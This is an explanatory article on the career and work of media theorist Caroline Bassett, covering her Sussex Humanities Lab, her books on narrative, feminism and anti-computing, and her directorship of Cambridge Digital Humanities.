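# Caroline Bassett: career, books and work at Sussex and Cambridge

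## Education, technology journalism and the Sussex years

Caroline Bassett is a media theorist and Professor of Digital Humanities at the University of Cambridge, where she directs Cambridge Digital Humanities, a centre for research and teaching. She belongs to the Faculty of English and is a Fellow of Corpus Christi College, according to Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Caroline Bassett*. She previously worked as a technology journalist and then taught for many years at the University of Sussex, where she co-founded the Sussex Humanities Lab.

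Digital humanities is the study of literature, history and culture with computational methods, and the study of computing as part of culture. The name is fairly new. Scholars who used computers to edit texts or search archives usually called their work humanities computing, and Pawlicka-Deger notes in *Laboratory* that the Center for Computing in the Humanities at King's College London became the Department of Digital Humanities only in 2011. Bassett came from a different field. "I was in digital media studies," she said in *Gender, technology, and resistance*, a September 2025 interview with Academia Europaea, the European academy of scholars that elected her in 2020. Scholars in that field interpreted computers, networks and mobile phones much as film scholars interpret films, and were less likely to use computers to interpret older material.

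Bassett now counts digital media studies, software studies and feminist work on science and technology among the main fields that shaped digital humanities (DH). She has said, "For me, DH is a cultural study, or it is nothing." She also recalled an old split in the field between "hacking" (building tools), which people valued, and "yacking" (talking), which they dismissed. She called the split highly gendered and credited feminists in the field with weakening it.

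Medium theory, which comes up often in Bassett's work, is the view that a medium's technical form shapes culture independently of the content it carries. The telephone, for example, would have changed how people live regardless of what they said on it. Media archaeology is a way of writing media history through forgotten, failed or abandoned technologies and ideas. Her publications in both areas, listed in the University of Cambridge's *Prof. Caroline Bassett*, include a chapter on the German medium theorist Friedrich Kittler and the mobile screen, and an "archaeology" of LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world popular in the 1990s.

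### From English literature to the computer press

Bassett took a first degree in English literature at University College London, and later a master's degree in media and a doctorate in digital media at Sussex. University of Sussex's *Prof Caroline Bassett* gives no dates for these degrees and no title for the doctoral thesis. She worked in journalism between her first degree and her doctorate. According to Cambridge in America's *Professor Caroline Bassett*, she spent several years as a journalist, working as a writer, an editor and a magazine editor.

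Bassett started on a magazine about the technology business. She told Academia Europaea that she was struck there by the gap between what the industry promised and what it made. Some of what it promised was "vapourware", the trade's word for products that companies announce long before they exist, if they ever do. She now calls such promises "industrial imaginaries". She also noticed how male the business was, and how companies designed and marketed computers as masculine things, which she describes with the sociologist Judy Wajcman's phrase "gendered masculine".

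She later worked for magazines about Apple's products, where she encountered Silicon Valley's myths about itself. She said the machines were beautiful and in some ways radical, but that their makers had imagined a white, Western, male user. She also "had a blast", met women who were hackers, designers, artists and campaigners, and learned from those who called themselves cyberfeminists. She says she was already sceptical of the claim that technology would benefit everyone when she entered academic life.

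She recalled this decades later, in an interview largely about a book against technological hype, so the account may be neater than the events were. Her early academic writing does support it. In March 1999 she gave a paper called "A manifesto against manifestos" at a cyberfeminist conference in Rotterdam. Three years later, in *Stretching Before and After*, Bassett (2002) directly challenged the idea of an "information revolution", in which information technology had broken with all earlier forms of social life. She observed that theorists had proclaimed this revolution so many times that it was hard to tie to any particular technology.

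In that article she criticised a celebratory kind of cyberfeminism. In the 1980s the theorist Donna Haraway had offered the cyborg, a hybrid of human and machine, as an ironic figure of opposition. Bassett argued that by 2002 employers wanted cyborgs too, such as the call centre operator connected to a network that monitored her work. In her view, a feminism that only celebrated the joining of women and machines had therefore lost its critical distance. It also had no account of a person who could act against the network. Bassett looked for one in the work of the philosophers Adriana Cavarero and Paul Ricoeur, who argued that a person's identity holds together over time as a story does. On this view, time online is one episode in a longer life, and the person living that life can still object to the episode's conditions. She described part of the article as tentative, but her interest in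 narrative lasted.

### Posts and collaborations at Sussex

Bassett rose at Sussex from lecturer to Reader (a British rank just below professor) and then to Professor, according to Academia Europaea's *Caroline Bassett*. She was Senior Lecturer in Digital Media in the Department of Media and Film when Manchester University Press published her first monograph, *The arc and the machine*, in December 2007. She later became Reader, and was a professor by January 2017.

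Sources give different titles for that chair. Harvell and Ball (2017), two senior librarians who were her colleagues at Sussex, call her Professor of Media and Communications in *Why we need to find time for digital humanities*. The university's profile lists her as Professor of Digital Media and Communications. Nothing suggests that there were two posts, and the university's wording is probably the formal one.

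The fullest picture of Bassett's middle years is *Caroline Bassett*, an undated profile by thealit, a women's cultural organisation in Bremen that had published an essay of hers in 2002. When it was written, she was a Reader at Sussex, where she directed the Centre for Material Digital Culture and led a university-wide research theme on digital and social media. She also chaired the digital section of ECREA, the European association for communication research, and taught master's courses on new developments in digital media. The profile already lists anti-computing, her name for hostile or dissenting responses to computers, as recent work.

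The University of Sussex credits Bassett with supervising seventeen doctoral students who finished between 2005 and 2016, most of them jointly. Their subjects ranged from digital encyclopedias to blogging and satire in China. One was Aristea Fotopoulou, whose 2012 thesis was on feminism and queer activism online. Another was "Dave Berry", whose 2007 thesis was on Creative Commons licences and the politics of code. He is almost certainly the David M. Berry who later founded the Sussex Humanities Lab with her.

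Until 2015 Bassett was also a co-investigator on the Communities and Culture Network+, part of a national research programme on the digital economy. The network funded research and brought researchers together with outside partners in one of four areas that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had identified as challenges. That year she published "Expertise: a report and a manifesto" in the journal *Convergence* with Fotopoulou and Kate Howland. Howland is missing from the Cambridge list of publications but appears in Lancaster University's *Items where Author is "Bassett, Caroline"*.

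Bassett worked for longer with two other collaborators, Maren Hartmann and Kate O'Riordan. She, Hartmann and two others wrote a 2001 chapter on mobile phones and how people conceive of space. The University of Sussex's *Caroline Bassett* places it among her earliest publications. Bassett, Hartmann and O'Riordan published an article on "technosociality" in 2011. Bassett and O'Riordan were also two of the four editors of *The Tablet Book* (2015), and they wrote *Furious* (2019) with Sarah Kember.

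The university profiles list her visiting posts without dates. She was Helsingin Sanomat Foundation Fellow at the Helsinki Collegium for Advanced Studies, a visiting scholar at McGill University's institute for gender and feminist studies in Montreal, and a Leverhulme Trust-funded visiting researcher at George Mason University in the United States. Cambridge's profile adds Södertörn University in Sweden but omits George Mason.

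### The Sussex Humanities Lab

The largest thing Bassett built at Sussex was a lab. In *An Interview with Caroline Bassett and Sally-Jane Norman* (Tulk, 2017), she and Norman, a co-director whose field was performance, said that the university held a peer-reviewed competition for its own money and their team won £3 million. The money covered four years. To become permanent, the lab had to show by the end of that period that it could sustain itself.

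Bassett was principal investigator, which meant she led the bid and was accountable for the money. One of her co-investigators, Berry (2014), made the public announcement in *The Sussex Humanities Lab*. Berry wrote that universities had divided the humanities according to older media, such as text, images and performance. He argued that these divisions make less sense once all of these media pass through computers, so scholars need new fields of study centred on digital objects. He wanted "another digital humanities" that drew on media studies, critical theory and medium theory, which he called critical digital humanities. Transplanting the existing digital humanities into the old departments would not, in his view, be enough.

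Bassett and Norman told Tulk that they had deliberately left the word "Digital" out of the lab's name to distance it from centres that existed mainly to provide technical services. In their view, money for digital infrastructure too often became the reason for a project and the research had to follow it, producing "projects where the (funded) tail wags the (confused) dog". They wanted the lab to study computing as well as use it, and to keep asking about gender, power and the supposed neutrality of automated systems. They acknowledged that critical theory can become too abstract. They also said that "in our lab we argue all the time", and that the members who came from cultural studies were always in tension with German medium theory.

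Recruitment followed in 2015. In July the university was advertising a four-year research fellowship in digital history, with a salary from £31,342, and NT2, a Montreal laboratory, reposted the notice as *Appel à candidature* (2015). Baker (2015), one of the first arrivals, described in *Inside Sussex Humanities Lab* about twenty people around a table, most of them new, trying to find common ground. He quoted the official vision, which was to make the humanities "fit for purpose in a digital age", and photographed the room, which had a small library, a lighting rig and a 4K television.

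Most of the £3 million went on people. By August 2017 the team had five and a half professors, none of them full-time on the project, four lecturers on fixed terms, five postdoctoral researchers, five doctoral students, two technicians and a project manager. The room had good audio equipment and fewer scanners than a text-based digital humanities centre would have. The directors played table tennis there but kept timetabled undergraduate classes out, because they expected it would otherwise become an ordinary teaching room within a term.

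The Sussex Humanities Lab held its official opening in London on 3 December 2015, in the Great Room of the Royal Society of Arts. In *Invitation to Sussex Humanities Lab Inaugural Lecture/Reception*, Wakeford (2015) announced two guest speakers: Lorna Hughes, Professor of Digital Humanities at Glasgow, and Jonathan Sterne, who held a chair in culture and technology at McGill. O'Riordan (2015) listed Bassett with them in the subject line of a second notice, *Sussex Humanities Lab Inaugural Lecture*.

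Accounts differ on who founded the lab. Berry's 2014 post and Wakeford's invitation list the same five directors: Bassett, Berry, Norman, the historian Tim Hitchcock and Rachel Thomson, from the social sciences. In *Sussex Digital Humanities Lab Report 2025*, Dennison, Eldridge and colleagues (2025) thank six founding directors, adding the computer scientist David Weir. The difference probably reflects how the lab treated computing at the start. In 2015 Baker described the informatics staff as "core associates" and did not count them among the directors, while the "half" in Bassett and Norman's five and a half professors stood for computing professors who took part ex officio. Weir may well have been involved from the beginning without the title. He was a joint director by 2025 and co-wrote the report, so the longer list comes partly from him.

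Sources give Bassett slightly different titles. Harvell and Ball call her Co-Director, while the university's profile lists her as Director. Wakeford wrote "Director and Co-Directors", with Bassett's name first, which fits a group that shared the work under one formal head. Dennison and colleagues say she was founding director from 2015 to 2019, the year she left for Cambridge.

In those years the lab ran a research network on automation anxiety, the recurring public fear of what automatic machines will do to work, culture and human life. Bassett wrote on the subject with Ben Roberts, now one of the lab's directors. The biggest early grant supported Connected Histories of the BBC, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and brought together more than 400 interviews from seven oral history collections.

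The partnership with the university library was less usual. Harvell and Ball report that librarians joined the lab as equal partners and that the lab paid for a research fellow based in the library. The lab and library also ran a pilot that tracked people's devices through the library's wireless network to learn how people used the crowded building. Bassett told Harvell and Ball that the arrangement was a new model of partnership, and they plainly agreed, but all three had helped to create it and the article includes no outside assessment.

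The lab continued beyond its original four years. It became one of the university's Centres of Excellence in 2023 and changed its name to the Sussex Digital Humanities Lab, adding the word "Digital", which its founders had deliberately left out. According to the lab's *About* page, the addition emphasises a shared interest in digital change. In the same year, Sichani, Baker and other past and present members published a history of the lab. *How to Avoid Being a DH Lab* traces its refusal to become a service for other departments and stresses the feminist principles behind it. By 2025 the lab's research had expanded into environmental work, music technology and games.

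Sources differ on how much money the lab has raised. Its *About* page lists more than £4 million in external research grants since the lab began. Dennison and colleagues report £11.0 million in external funding over ten years, from 168 bids worth £49.8 million, or about 22% of the amount requested. The lower figure may be out of date, or it may exclude money that was not strictly for research. Both figures exceed the original £3 million, and a University of Sussex news item describes the lab as now self-sustaining, though it needs a steady supply of bids to remain so.

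Bassett, a founder of the lab, wrote a tribute for its ten-year report. She praised its "stellar reputation" for research on digital change and argued that attacks on the arts and humanities made such work more necessary. Sussex still lists her as an associate of the lab.

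## Three books on narrative, feminism and resistance to computers

Bassett's three main books all argue against the idea that computers replace whatever came before them. *The Arc and the Machine* (2007) is about storytelling, *Furious* (2019) is about gender, and *Anti-computing* (2021) is about opponents of computers whom historians have mostly forgotten. *Anti-computing* took her the longest to write and has the widest range.

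### Narrative after the database

In *The Arc and the Machine: Narrative and New Media*, Bassett asked whether stories still matter when people keep so much of what they know in databases. Users can call up items in a database in any order, but much of a story's meaning depends on the order of its events. If people now search and sort, they might seem to need stories less.

Bassett (2021) later summed up her answer in *Anti-computing*, arguing that narrative and database are not separate and that narrative survives the rise of the database. She also pointed out that scholars have been trying to analyse stories computationally for a century or more. By narrative she seems to mean more than the plots of novels. Her 2002 article had already borrowed Ricoeur's idea that a person's identity holds together as a story does. On that view, people who spend their days with databases still have to tell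 stories to make sense of their own lives.

Some theorists disagree, including the German media archaeologist Wolfgang Ernst. He holds that historians who tell the story of a medium impose a human order on machines that operate in a different kind of time, and he would rather study the hardware. Bassett replies that the symbolic and the technical are hard to separate once a machine is running. Her example is ELIZA, an early conversation program whose cover story was that it was a therapist. She argues that this story shaped how people received the program as much as its code did.

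The book was reprinted in paperback in 2014, according to Cambridge's list of her publications.

### *Furious* and the question "good for whom?"

Bassett wrote *Furious: Technological Feminism and Digital Futures* with Sarah Kember and her Sussex colleague Kate O'Riordan. In the book, they call it "an angry feminist intervention" against the masculine character of computing and of the theory written about it. Pluto Press published it in November 2019, though Bassett's later bibliography dates it to 2020.

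Bassett and her colleagues start by objecting to the way people celebrate whatever is new, trust in technical fixes and promise a future of empowered consumers. Bassett told Academia Europaea that such promises "endlessly revert to the universal". When promoters say that technology is "for good", she asks "good for whom, in what way, and where?" The same development can help one group and make life worse for another. She thinks people who call technology evil make the same mistake, because they too assume that it affects everyone alike.

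She then argues that people who believe a new technology resets the world have little reason to think about older injustices, such as centuries of discrimination against women, and can argue about the future as if everyone were starting from an equal position. Her example is calls to develop technologies that will protect "future people", which she thinks distract from harm that computing does to people now. She borrows the phrase "cruel optimism" from the theorist Lauren Berlant, who used it for hopes that get in the way of the good life they seem to offer.

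The three authors also complained that their fellow digital humanities scholars venerate technical forms and write and cite in gendered ways, according to *New Publication*, Cambridge Digital Humanities' notice of the book.

Asking "Good for whom?" is useful because it makes a vague promise specific. Bassett says that she and her co-authors are not against computing in general and want people to weigh the harm it does to particular groups, regions and the environment. Neither the question nor this position settles what to do when a technology helps some people and hurts others. An endorsement on a bookseller's page praises the book's "new ways of thinking, feeling, and writing", but publishers choose endorsements that help to sell a book.

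### What Bassett means by anti-computing

*Anti-computing: Dissent and the Machine* began with an interview in 2010, when Bassett met Alice Mary Hilton, a programmer and activist who had organised a conference on automation in New York in 1964. Bassett started the book at Sussex and finished it at Cambridge, and says she wrote it "in three halves at least". Kember and O'Riordan urged her to keep going. The copyright date is 2021, but Manchester University Press gives the publication date as February 2022. The publisher also offers a free electronic edition.

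Bassett uses "anti-computing" to cover organised campaigns and works of philosophy as well as vaguer dislikes. Her examples range from British print workers who fought electronic page make-up in the 1980s to train passengers who just want quiet. She told CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, that an anti-computing league in England once had as many paid-up members as the country had computers.

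Bassett also uses "anti-computing" as the name for a method of returning to past objections to computers to show that people once imagined other ways of using them, or of doing without them. Histories of computing usually tell a story of steady advance and treat such objections as temporary obstacles. She doesn't count herself among the objectors ("I am not declaring for anti-computing") and admits that if their aim was to have fewer computers, they failed completely.

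### Eight kinds of objection

Bassett argues that, in practice, hostility to computers always involves both the machine and the society around it. People tend to explain this hostility either by something threatening about the machines themselves or by the wrong people controlling them. Bassett thinks this division is false and also helps the powerful avoid blame. It lets Mark Zuckerberg say that culture, not his technology, produces violence on social media, and it lets governments that have encouraged racial hatred blame social media companies.

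She proposes eight overlapping types instead.

| Type | The objection | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Computers escape human control, or give states and companies too much of it | Opposition to mass surveillance |
| Lively computers | Machines will displace people | Fear of robots as carers and teachers |
| Hollowed-out life | Screens and platforms impoverish everyday contact | Digital detox camps |
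| Threat to culture | Code and data will crowd out older arts | Worry that games will replace stories |
| General accident | Complex systems will cause disasters that nobody intended | Market crashes caused by automated trading |
| "Horrible humans" | Computers let people get away with behaving badly | Anger about online trolling |
| Standardisation | Computers reduce judgement and difference to numbers | Dislike of management by data |
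| Too much information | People produce more than anyone can interpret | Complaints of information overload |

Bassett calls the list provisional and says it doesn't come from a "robust, data-driven investigation". Some people she showed it to wanted to add a type or two. She also sorts objections by emotion, from anger and boredom to joy.

### Why people forget objections, and how they return

Many objections disappear along with the machines that provoked them. Trade unions once wanted iron aprons to protect pregnant women from early computer screens, a demand that sounds bizarre now that screens have changed and the worry has faded. Other objections fade without any such change in the technology. Bassett asks her readers whether they once objected to automated passport gates on principle, and whether they can remember when they stopped.

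She explains this forgetting at three levels. The first is technical. A general-purpose computer has to put one program aside to run the next, and a good interface makes users forget the code between them and their work. The second is commercial. Companies advertise what is new in each upgrade and quietly keep enough of the old version for people to go on using it. The third is economic. The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood argued that markets turned into capitalism when taking part in them became compulsory. Bassett thinks computing has become compulsory in much the same way, so people find it hard to imagine that it could have taken any other form.

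The technical level is the least convincing of these. The fact that a computer clears its working memory does little to explain why voters forget a campaign against surveillance. The commercial argument is stronger, because companies have a reason to keep their customers' attention on the next product.

Bassett borrows an idea from Valerie Traub, a historian of sexuality, to explain how old objections to computers return. Traub noticed that certain ideas about the body fade from view for long periods and then matter intensely again in a changed form, a pattern she called "cycles of salience". Bassett finds the same pattern, much compressed, in the seventy years or so of modern computing. She calls it "erratically predictable", meaning that objections will come back but nobody can say when. In the 1990s, for instance, some photographers opposed digital editing because it undermined the photograph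 as evidence. That argument died down until deepfakes (convincing fake images and videos) revived much of it.

Bassett defends media archaeology's interest in forgotten oddities. She says the best of this work shows how the mainstream came to look natural, and she chose her own less obvious cases partly for that reason. She concedes that some of the work is uninteresting, and she quotes Scott Anthony, a critic who complained in 2012 that scholars in the field prize "the 'what if' of roads not taken" over the present.

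### Hannah Arendt and the end of work

Hilton's conference met at the Hotel Madison in New York in June 1964 and cost $7.50 to attend. Its subject was "cybernation", a word the political scientist Donald Michael had coined for automation combined with computers. Michael had predicted mass unemployment. Many speakers were more hopeful, and several had signed *The Triple Revolution*, a report that called for an economy in which people would no longer need a job to live.

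The speakers disagreed about who would benefit. James Boggs, a Black car worker and civil rights activist, wanted an end to wage labour, but he warned that African Americans had been the last hired into many unionised jobs and would be the first to lose them. Victor Perlo, on the communist left, expected new work for programmers and astronauts. The feminist Betty Friedan said that middle-class housewives already knew what involuntary leisure was like, and asked, "Will you let women in?" Decades later, Hilton told Bassett that she did not remember Friedan being there, but Friedan's remarks are in the published proceedings.

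In a bleak paper, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt accepted that full automation was coming but rejected the idea that it would make art and culture flourish. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she had divided active life into labour, which keeps people alive; work, which makes lasting objects; and action, which people take together in public, as in politics. At the conference she argued that human beings can adapt because the world they deal with shapes them, and that even dull labour keeps them in contact with that world. If machines took labour away and nothing replaced it, most people would be left with nothing to adapt to and with "vacant time", which she called "nothingness".

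She also discussed computers that played chess, and said that if a machine could do something that had seemed to mark human intelligence, people should choose a different mark.

Bassett concludes that "Arendt was anti-computing". The label is a little strong for someone who worried mainly about a life without labour or politics, and whose interest in cybernation was, as Bassett says, brief. By 1970 Arendt thought technology's threat to the survival of whole nations mattered more than unemployment. Bassett also criticises Arendt for insisting on speaking about the "average citizen" and having little to say to Boggs or Friedan, who had in effect asked the question that Bassett and her co-authors later asked in *Furious*.

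Cybernation never arrived on the scale the conference expected, and by 1966 one participant was calling the episode a "scare". Bassett thinks the debate also ended for political reasons. The sociologist Daniel Bell offered a more comfortable account of a coming "knowledge society", and his view won. When the word "cyberculture" came back in the 1980s, people used it mostly for life and identity online and had dropped the questions about work.

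Bassett developed this history with Ben Roberts, her collaborator on automation anxiety at Sussex. Their article "Automation now and then: automation fevers, anxieties and utopias" appeared in *New Formations* in 2019, according to the University of Sussex. In the book, she cites it on Bell's victory and to support her claim that a new age of automation anxiety has begun. In the acknowledgements, she says Roberts's thinking influenced her account of both periods "very directly".

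### Joseph Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966, although Bassett's chapter dates it to the early 1970s. A user typed a sentence, and the program picked out key words and followed a script to produce a reply. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting back what they said. Weizenbaum chose the role because such a therapist can respond to almost anything with a small stock of phrases.

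The reception of ELIZA appalled Joseph Weizenbaum. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program. Some psychiatrists thought it could become a nearly automatic form of treatment. Others believed he had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, though he knew how easily ELIZA could produce nonsense.

Weizenbaum replied in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing that people had come to treat reason as if it were the same thing as logic. A computer works on a formal model, and a model always leaves something out. Here that includes things people know because they have bodies and because others have treated them as human. He thought computers would get better at imitation, but said that even a perfect imitation would leave open the ethical question of what people ought to use them for. He wanted limits on where computers could be used.

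Bassett admires this but thinks Weizenbaum was unfair to his own program. She places ELIZA in a quarrel between Rogers and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Skinner wanted to improve people's conduct by changing the conditions around them, with no need for an inner self. Rogers wanted patients to understand themselves and decide how to live. Weizenbaum feared a mechanical, Skinnerian view of human beings, yet he had built a machine that fitted Rogers's view, because people talked to it about themselves. Bassett writes that "ELIZA invites narrative," which makes it the best example of the claim in *The Arc and the Machine* that stories survive inside computing.

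She presents this partly as a thought experiment. Weizenbaum could easily answer that the users did all the storytelling. Bassett agrees that the program understood nothing. Her claim is about the person and the program together, and it's plausible that some people learned something about themselves from the exchange. Her suggestion that this makes ELIZA a machine with "anti-computational impulses" is much more doubtful.

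She also wrote about ELIZA in "The computational therapeutic", an article printed in the journal *AI and Society* in 2019. The chapter stays close to Weizenbaum's own time, but in the article she followed Skinner's ideas forward to the "nudges" that companies and governments now use to steer behaviour.

### Do present fears only repeat old ones?

Bassett told CRASSH that current worries about control, power and being human are "not new at all, nor even exceptional". She added that she was objecting to "exceptional" in the sense of cutting those worries off from their history. In the book she qualifies the claim further, saying that many but not all parts of these worries are familiar, and that something new appears each time they return.

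Bassett tested her eight types in 2020 with a search on Amazon. She began with three or four books hostile to computing and followed the site's recommendations until she had sixty-four, most less than five years old. She looked mainly at their titles, blurbs and readers' comments, and calls the procedure "barely" a method. The types still worked, but they "strain and bulge". People who complained about too much information, for example, now worried at least as much about the filters that were supposed to help. The "horrible humans" type now also covered social media companies' role in political extremism. Objections to standardisation now extended to machine-learning systems that pick up racial and gender bias from their data.

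This is weak evidence that the fears are the same, because Amazon recommends similar books and the eight types are so broad that it's hard to think of a complaint that wouldn't fit at least one. The search does show that the list is useful for sorting complaints and noticing what has changed.

Even if the fears were identical, they could still be correct. A fear can return because its cause never went away. For example, Bassett says that nobody resolved the issues raised by the 1960s campaigns against government databases, although the worst predictions haven't come true "(yet)". A prediction can also fail several times and then come true because the machines have improved. The speakers of 1964 were wrong about how soon work would end, but we can't infer from their mistake what a more capable machine will do. Bassett allows for this, since she expects each return to differ from the last,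 but she offers no way to tell in advance which warning is right. That requires looking at the particular technology and at who owns it.

Bassett is more interested in what people do with their objections. She had planned a chapter on total refusal but found almost no examples, since even people who reject modern civilisation tend to use the internet. Many of the books on Amazon offered self-help, such as ways to log off or cope with trolls. She thinks that self-help and moral disgust at other users both turn a political problem into a personal one. At the end of the book she takes a side and supports "systematic critique", meaning criticism of the economic system that computers serve.

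## The Cambridge professorship and Cambridge Digital Humanities

Bassett moved to Cambridge in 2019 to take up a new professorship of digital humanities, which included directing Cambridge Digital Humanities, a research centre then two years old. According to the centre's advertisement for the post, the professor would provide "academic and intellectual leadership" in the field across the university, set the centre's overall vision and oversee its divisions. The university also expected original research, though only "a significant proportion" of it had to concern digital humanities.

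The advertisement offered the new professor a chance to contribute to "a relevant Faculty" rather than tying the chair to a department. Bassett joined English, the subject of her first degree. Cambridge Digital Humanities announced that the appointment would take effect on 1 September 2019. In Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *What does it means to be human in a technological world?*, she said that although she sits in English, she "floats". When Academia Europaea elected her in 2020, it placed her in its section for film, media and visual studies.

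Corpus Christi, one of the university's colleges, made her a Professorial Fellow. An early college profile also lists her as Director of Studies in English, overseeing undergraduates' work in the subject, and as an adviser on postgraduate admissions.

Bassett is the first Professor of Digital Humanities at Cambridge and the second director of Cambridge Digital Humanities. The first director was John Rink, a musicologist.

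### The centre before 2019

Cambridge had a Literary and Linguistic Computing Centre by 1964. The present centre, Cambridge Digital Humanities (CDH), grew out of a Digital Humanities Network that the university funded from 2011 to bring together researchers in different departments. Anne Alexander helped write the funding application and became the network's coordinator in October 2011. In CRASSH's *Cambridge Digital Humanities 5 questions to Anne Alexander*, she said that the university reviewed its work in the field in 2016, comparing itself with centres elsewhere and asking whether it had enough staff and facilities. One result of the review was the founding of CDH in 2017.

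Alexander described CDH as a "framework" for work already going on around the university, and said its designers had not meant it to be an institution in its own right. It had four divisions: research, a lab that gave projects technical help, a training programme and the old network.

Much of the early training was practical, but critical study of computing was also under way at Cambridge before Bassett arrived. CRASSH's *Cambridge Digital Humanities* lists workshops on collecting data from websites, turning scanned pages into searchable text and making podcasts. There was also a workshop in May 2018 on how algorithms affect the way people see race and gender, and a panel in July 2019 on "the real people behind artificial intelligence". Alexander's programme already had a theme on the ethics of big data.

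### Between two Schools, a library and CRASSH

Cambridge groups its faculties into Schools. Cambridge Digital Humanities (CDH) belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, which shares it with the School of Humanities and Social Sciences. CDH also works with the University Library and the university's museums and collections. It says that its technical arm, CDH Labs, is in the library, where software engineers support research projects. Besides its core team, the centre has Methods Fellows, who design and teach workshops on techniques they know well, and associates from around the university.

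Sources differ on CDH's relationship with CRASSH, which has hosted it administratively. In November 2023, Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Cambridge Digital Humanities*, an entry in a national register of research centres, listed CRASSH as CDH's parent body. But the University of Cambridge's *School of Arts and Humanities organogram* shows the two as separate units, with Bassett as head of CDH, and a 2025 job advertisement mentions only a "formal affiliation". Most likely, CRASSH handled CDH's administration and CDH otherwise ran itself.

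The centre's best-known short courses are its data schools. It planned the first, on cultural heritage, as a five-day course at the University Library in March 2020, but postponed it as the pandemic began and ran it online over two weeks in March 2021. Academics and people from galleries, libraries, archives and museums learned together how to create and analyse digital collections. A Social Data School followed in June 2021. According to King's College London's *Cambridge Digital Humanities at the University of Cambridge*, the schools are meant to make methods of collecting and analysing data available to more people and to promote their ethical use.

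The Mary Jaharis Center's *University Lectureship in Digital Humanities, University of Cambridge* (2021), a copy of the job notice, shows that in August 2021 the university was looking for a lecturer to run a new MPhil, a master's course, which it planned to launch in September 2022. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Cambridge Digital Humanities*, confirms that the first MPhil students started in 2022 and the first PhD students in 2024. CDH designs and teaches the courses, while the Faculty of English formally governs them. By 2024 Leonardo Impett, who studies art and visual culture with computers, was running the MPhil.

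Students on the Cambridge Digital Humanities MPhil learn to use digital tools at an introductory level and study the ethics and politics of digital culture. The centre tells applicants that it "is not an advanced 'coding' course". Some students then go back to their original subjects, and others look for work in museums, archives or the media. The centre says those who want to stay for a PhD normally need a mark of at least 70 both for the course as a whole and for the dissertation or portfolio.

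The university's descriptions of CDH don't include totals for students, staff or income, so it is hard to say how much the centre has grown or to compare it with the Sussex Humanities Lab, which has published the value of its bids and grants. CDH mentions "successful grant capture" and a growing team, but it is also asking for donations.

### What Bassett did at Cambridge

Bassett was director when the centre began to award degrees. According to the job notice for the MPhil lecturer, the person hired would develop the course with "the CDH Director and Learning Director", so she very probably helped to shape it, though it is impossible to say which parts were hers. The notice's broad definition of digital humanities included digital media studies, medium theory and "cultural critique". Bassett had worked on all of these for years, and the wording probably reflects her influence. In June 2022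 the centre also held an event on Connected Histories of the BBC, the oral history project from her old lab at Sussex.

Alexander deserves much of the credit for the practical teaching. She was Learning Director when the MPhil began. Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Public Keynote* (2026) calls her Director of Methods Programmes and says she has held that post since the centre was founded. She was a founding contributor to the data schools, where she trains journalists to investigate AI systems and the infrastructure behind them. On 14 January 2027, at a data school on the programming language Python, she is due to give a public lecture about her year-long investigation of Britain's data centres for a non-profit newsroom.

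Two projects can be credited to Bassett more directly, because she led them.

The first was a network called Intersections, Feminism, Technology and Digital Humanities (IFTe). In July 2020 Bassett and Kylie Jarrett of Maynooth University won one of twelve grants for joint British and Irish work, according to the Irish Research Council's *AHRC-IRC UK-Ireland Digital Humanities Networking Awards* (2020). That council and Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) provided the money. Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Intersections, Feminism, Technology and Digital Humanities* says the network aimed to correct the gender imbalance in computing and to "un-code" the assumptions about gender built into digital systems. Its approach was intersectional, meaning it considered sexism together with other kinds of discrimination, such as racism.

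In 2021 the network ran four online workshops on archives. It invited archivists, artists and community organisations as well as academics, and asked them to think of other ways to collect and store material, according to the Digital Repository of Ireland's *Transforming Archives*. It also published "The Chain", a series of entries in which each contributor responded to the previous entry and suggested what might come next.

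Maynooth University's *Creative Practice Embodied Knowledges* dates Bassett's IFTe network to 2020–21 and names it as one of the origins of Full Stack Feminism, a larger project funded by the same two councils to develop a feminist framework for digital arts and humanities. The Sussex Humanities Lab ran the new project with Maynooth and Technological University Dublin, and Cambridge was only a partner, according to Eventbrite's *Full Stack Feminism in Digital Humanities*.

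Her second project, Walking the Landscape, ran from September 2021 to August 2022. Bassett was principal investigator and Elenor Ling, a curator at the Fitzwilliam Museum in Cambridge, was co-investigator. They took prints of works by the painter John Constable back to the Stour Valley, on the border of Suffolk and Essex, where he grew up. Small groups walked with an app that showed where he had composed particular views, so they could compare the picture with the place. Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Walking the Landscape new film on the Constable Project* names Michel de Certeau, a French theorist who wrote about walking as part of everyday life, as the inspiration. In it, Bassett said she wanted a "slow, meditative, moving engagement" with the work.

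The team wanted to know how much or how little technology such a walk needs. One walk was for blind and partially sighted people. Cambridge Digital Library's *Walking with Constable* describes the 3D-printed objects they could handle, including copies of two pieces of wood from an old windmill at East Bergholt on which Constable had carved graffiti. These objects went with "Spring", a print that shows the mill.

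CDH attributes the project's funding to a research growth network at the University Library, while the Fitzwilliam Museum's *Walking the Landscape* lists a Research England award, CDH itself and a university programme for research on collections. These may be overlapping descriptions of the same money, or the project may have received several small grants. CDH presents the project mostly as a set of questions, such as whether people look differently at a print when they carry it through the place it depicts. The project is better evidence of how Bassett likes to work than of what digital tools do for museum visitors.

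### "A cultural study, or it is nothing"

Bassett's remark about digital humanities is part of an old argument about the field's purpose. According to *Genealogies of the Digital Humanities* (2018), when scholars still called the field humanities computing, they associated it so strongly with tools and archives that other departments came to treat it as technical support. Some people in the field took pride in building things and had little patience for theory. Others thought it neglected a large part of its subject. Alan Liu, in *Where Is Cultural Criticism in the Digital Humanities?*, complained that digital humanists seldom connected their work on data and tools to criticism of society.

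Bassett sides with Liu. She objects to the dismissal of theory as "yacking", and she told Academia Europaea that the argument that "practice without critical thinking makes no sense" now has more support. Her reason is that technology is "never purely technical". She gave the alumni magazine the example of self-driving cars, which raise questions about how people treat one another and who has power over whom. She thinks those are questions for the humanities, even though the cars seem to have little to do with literature or philosophy.

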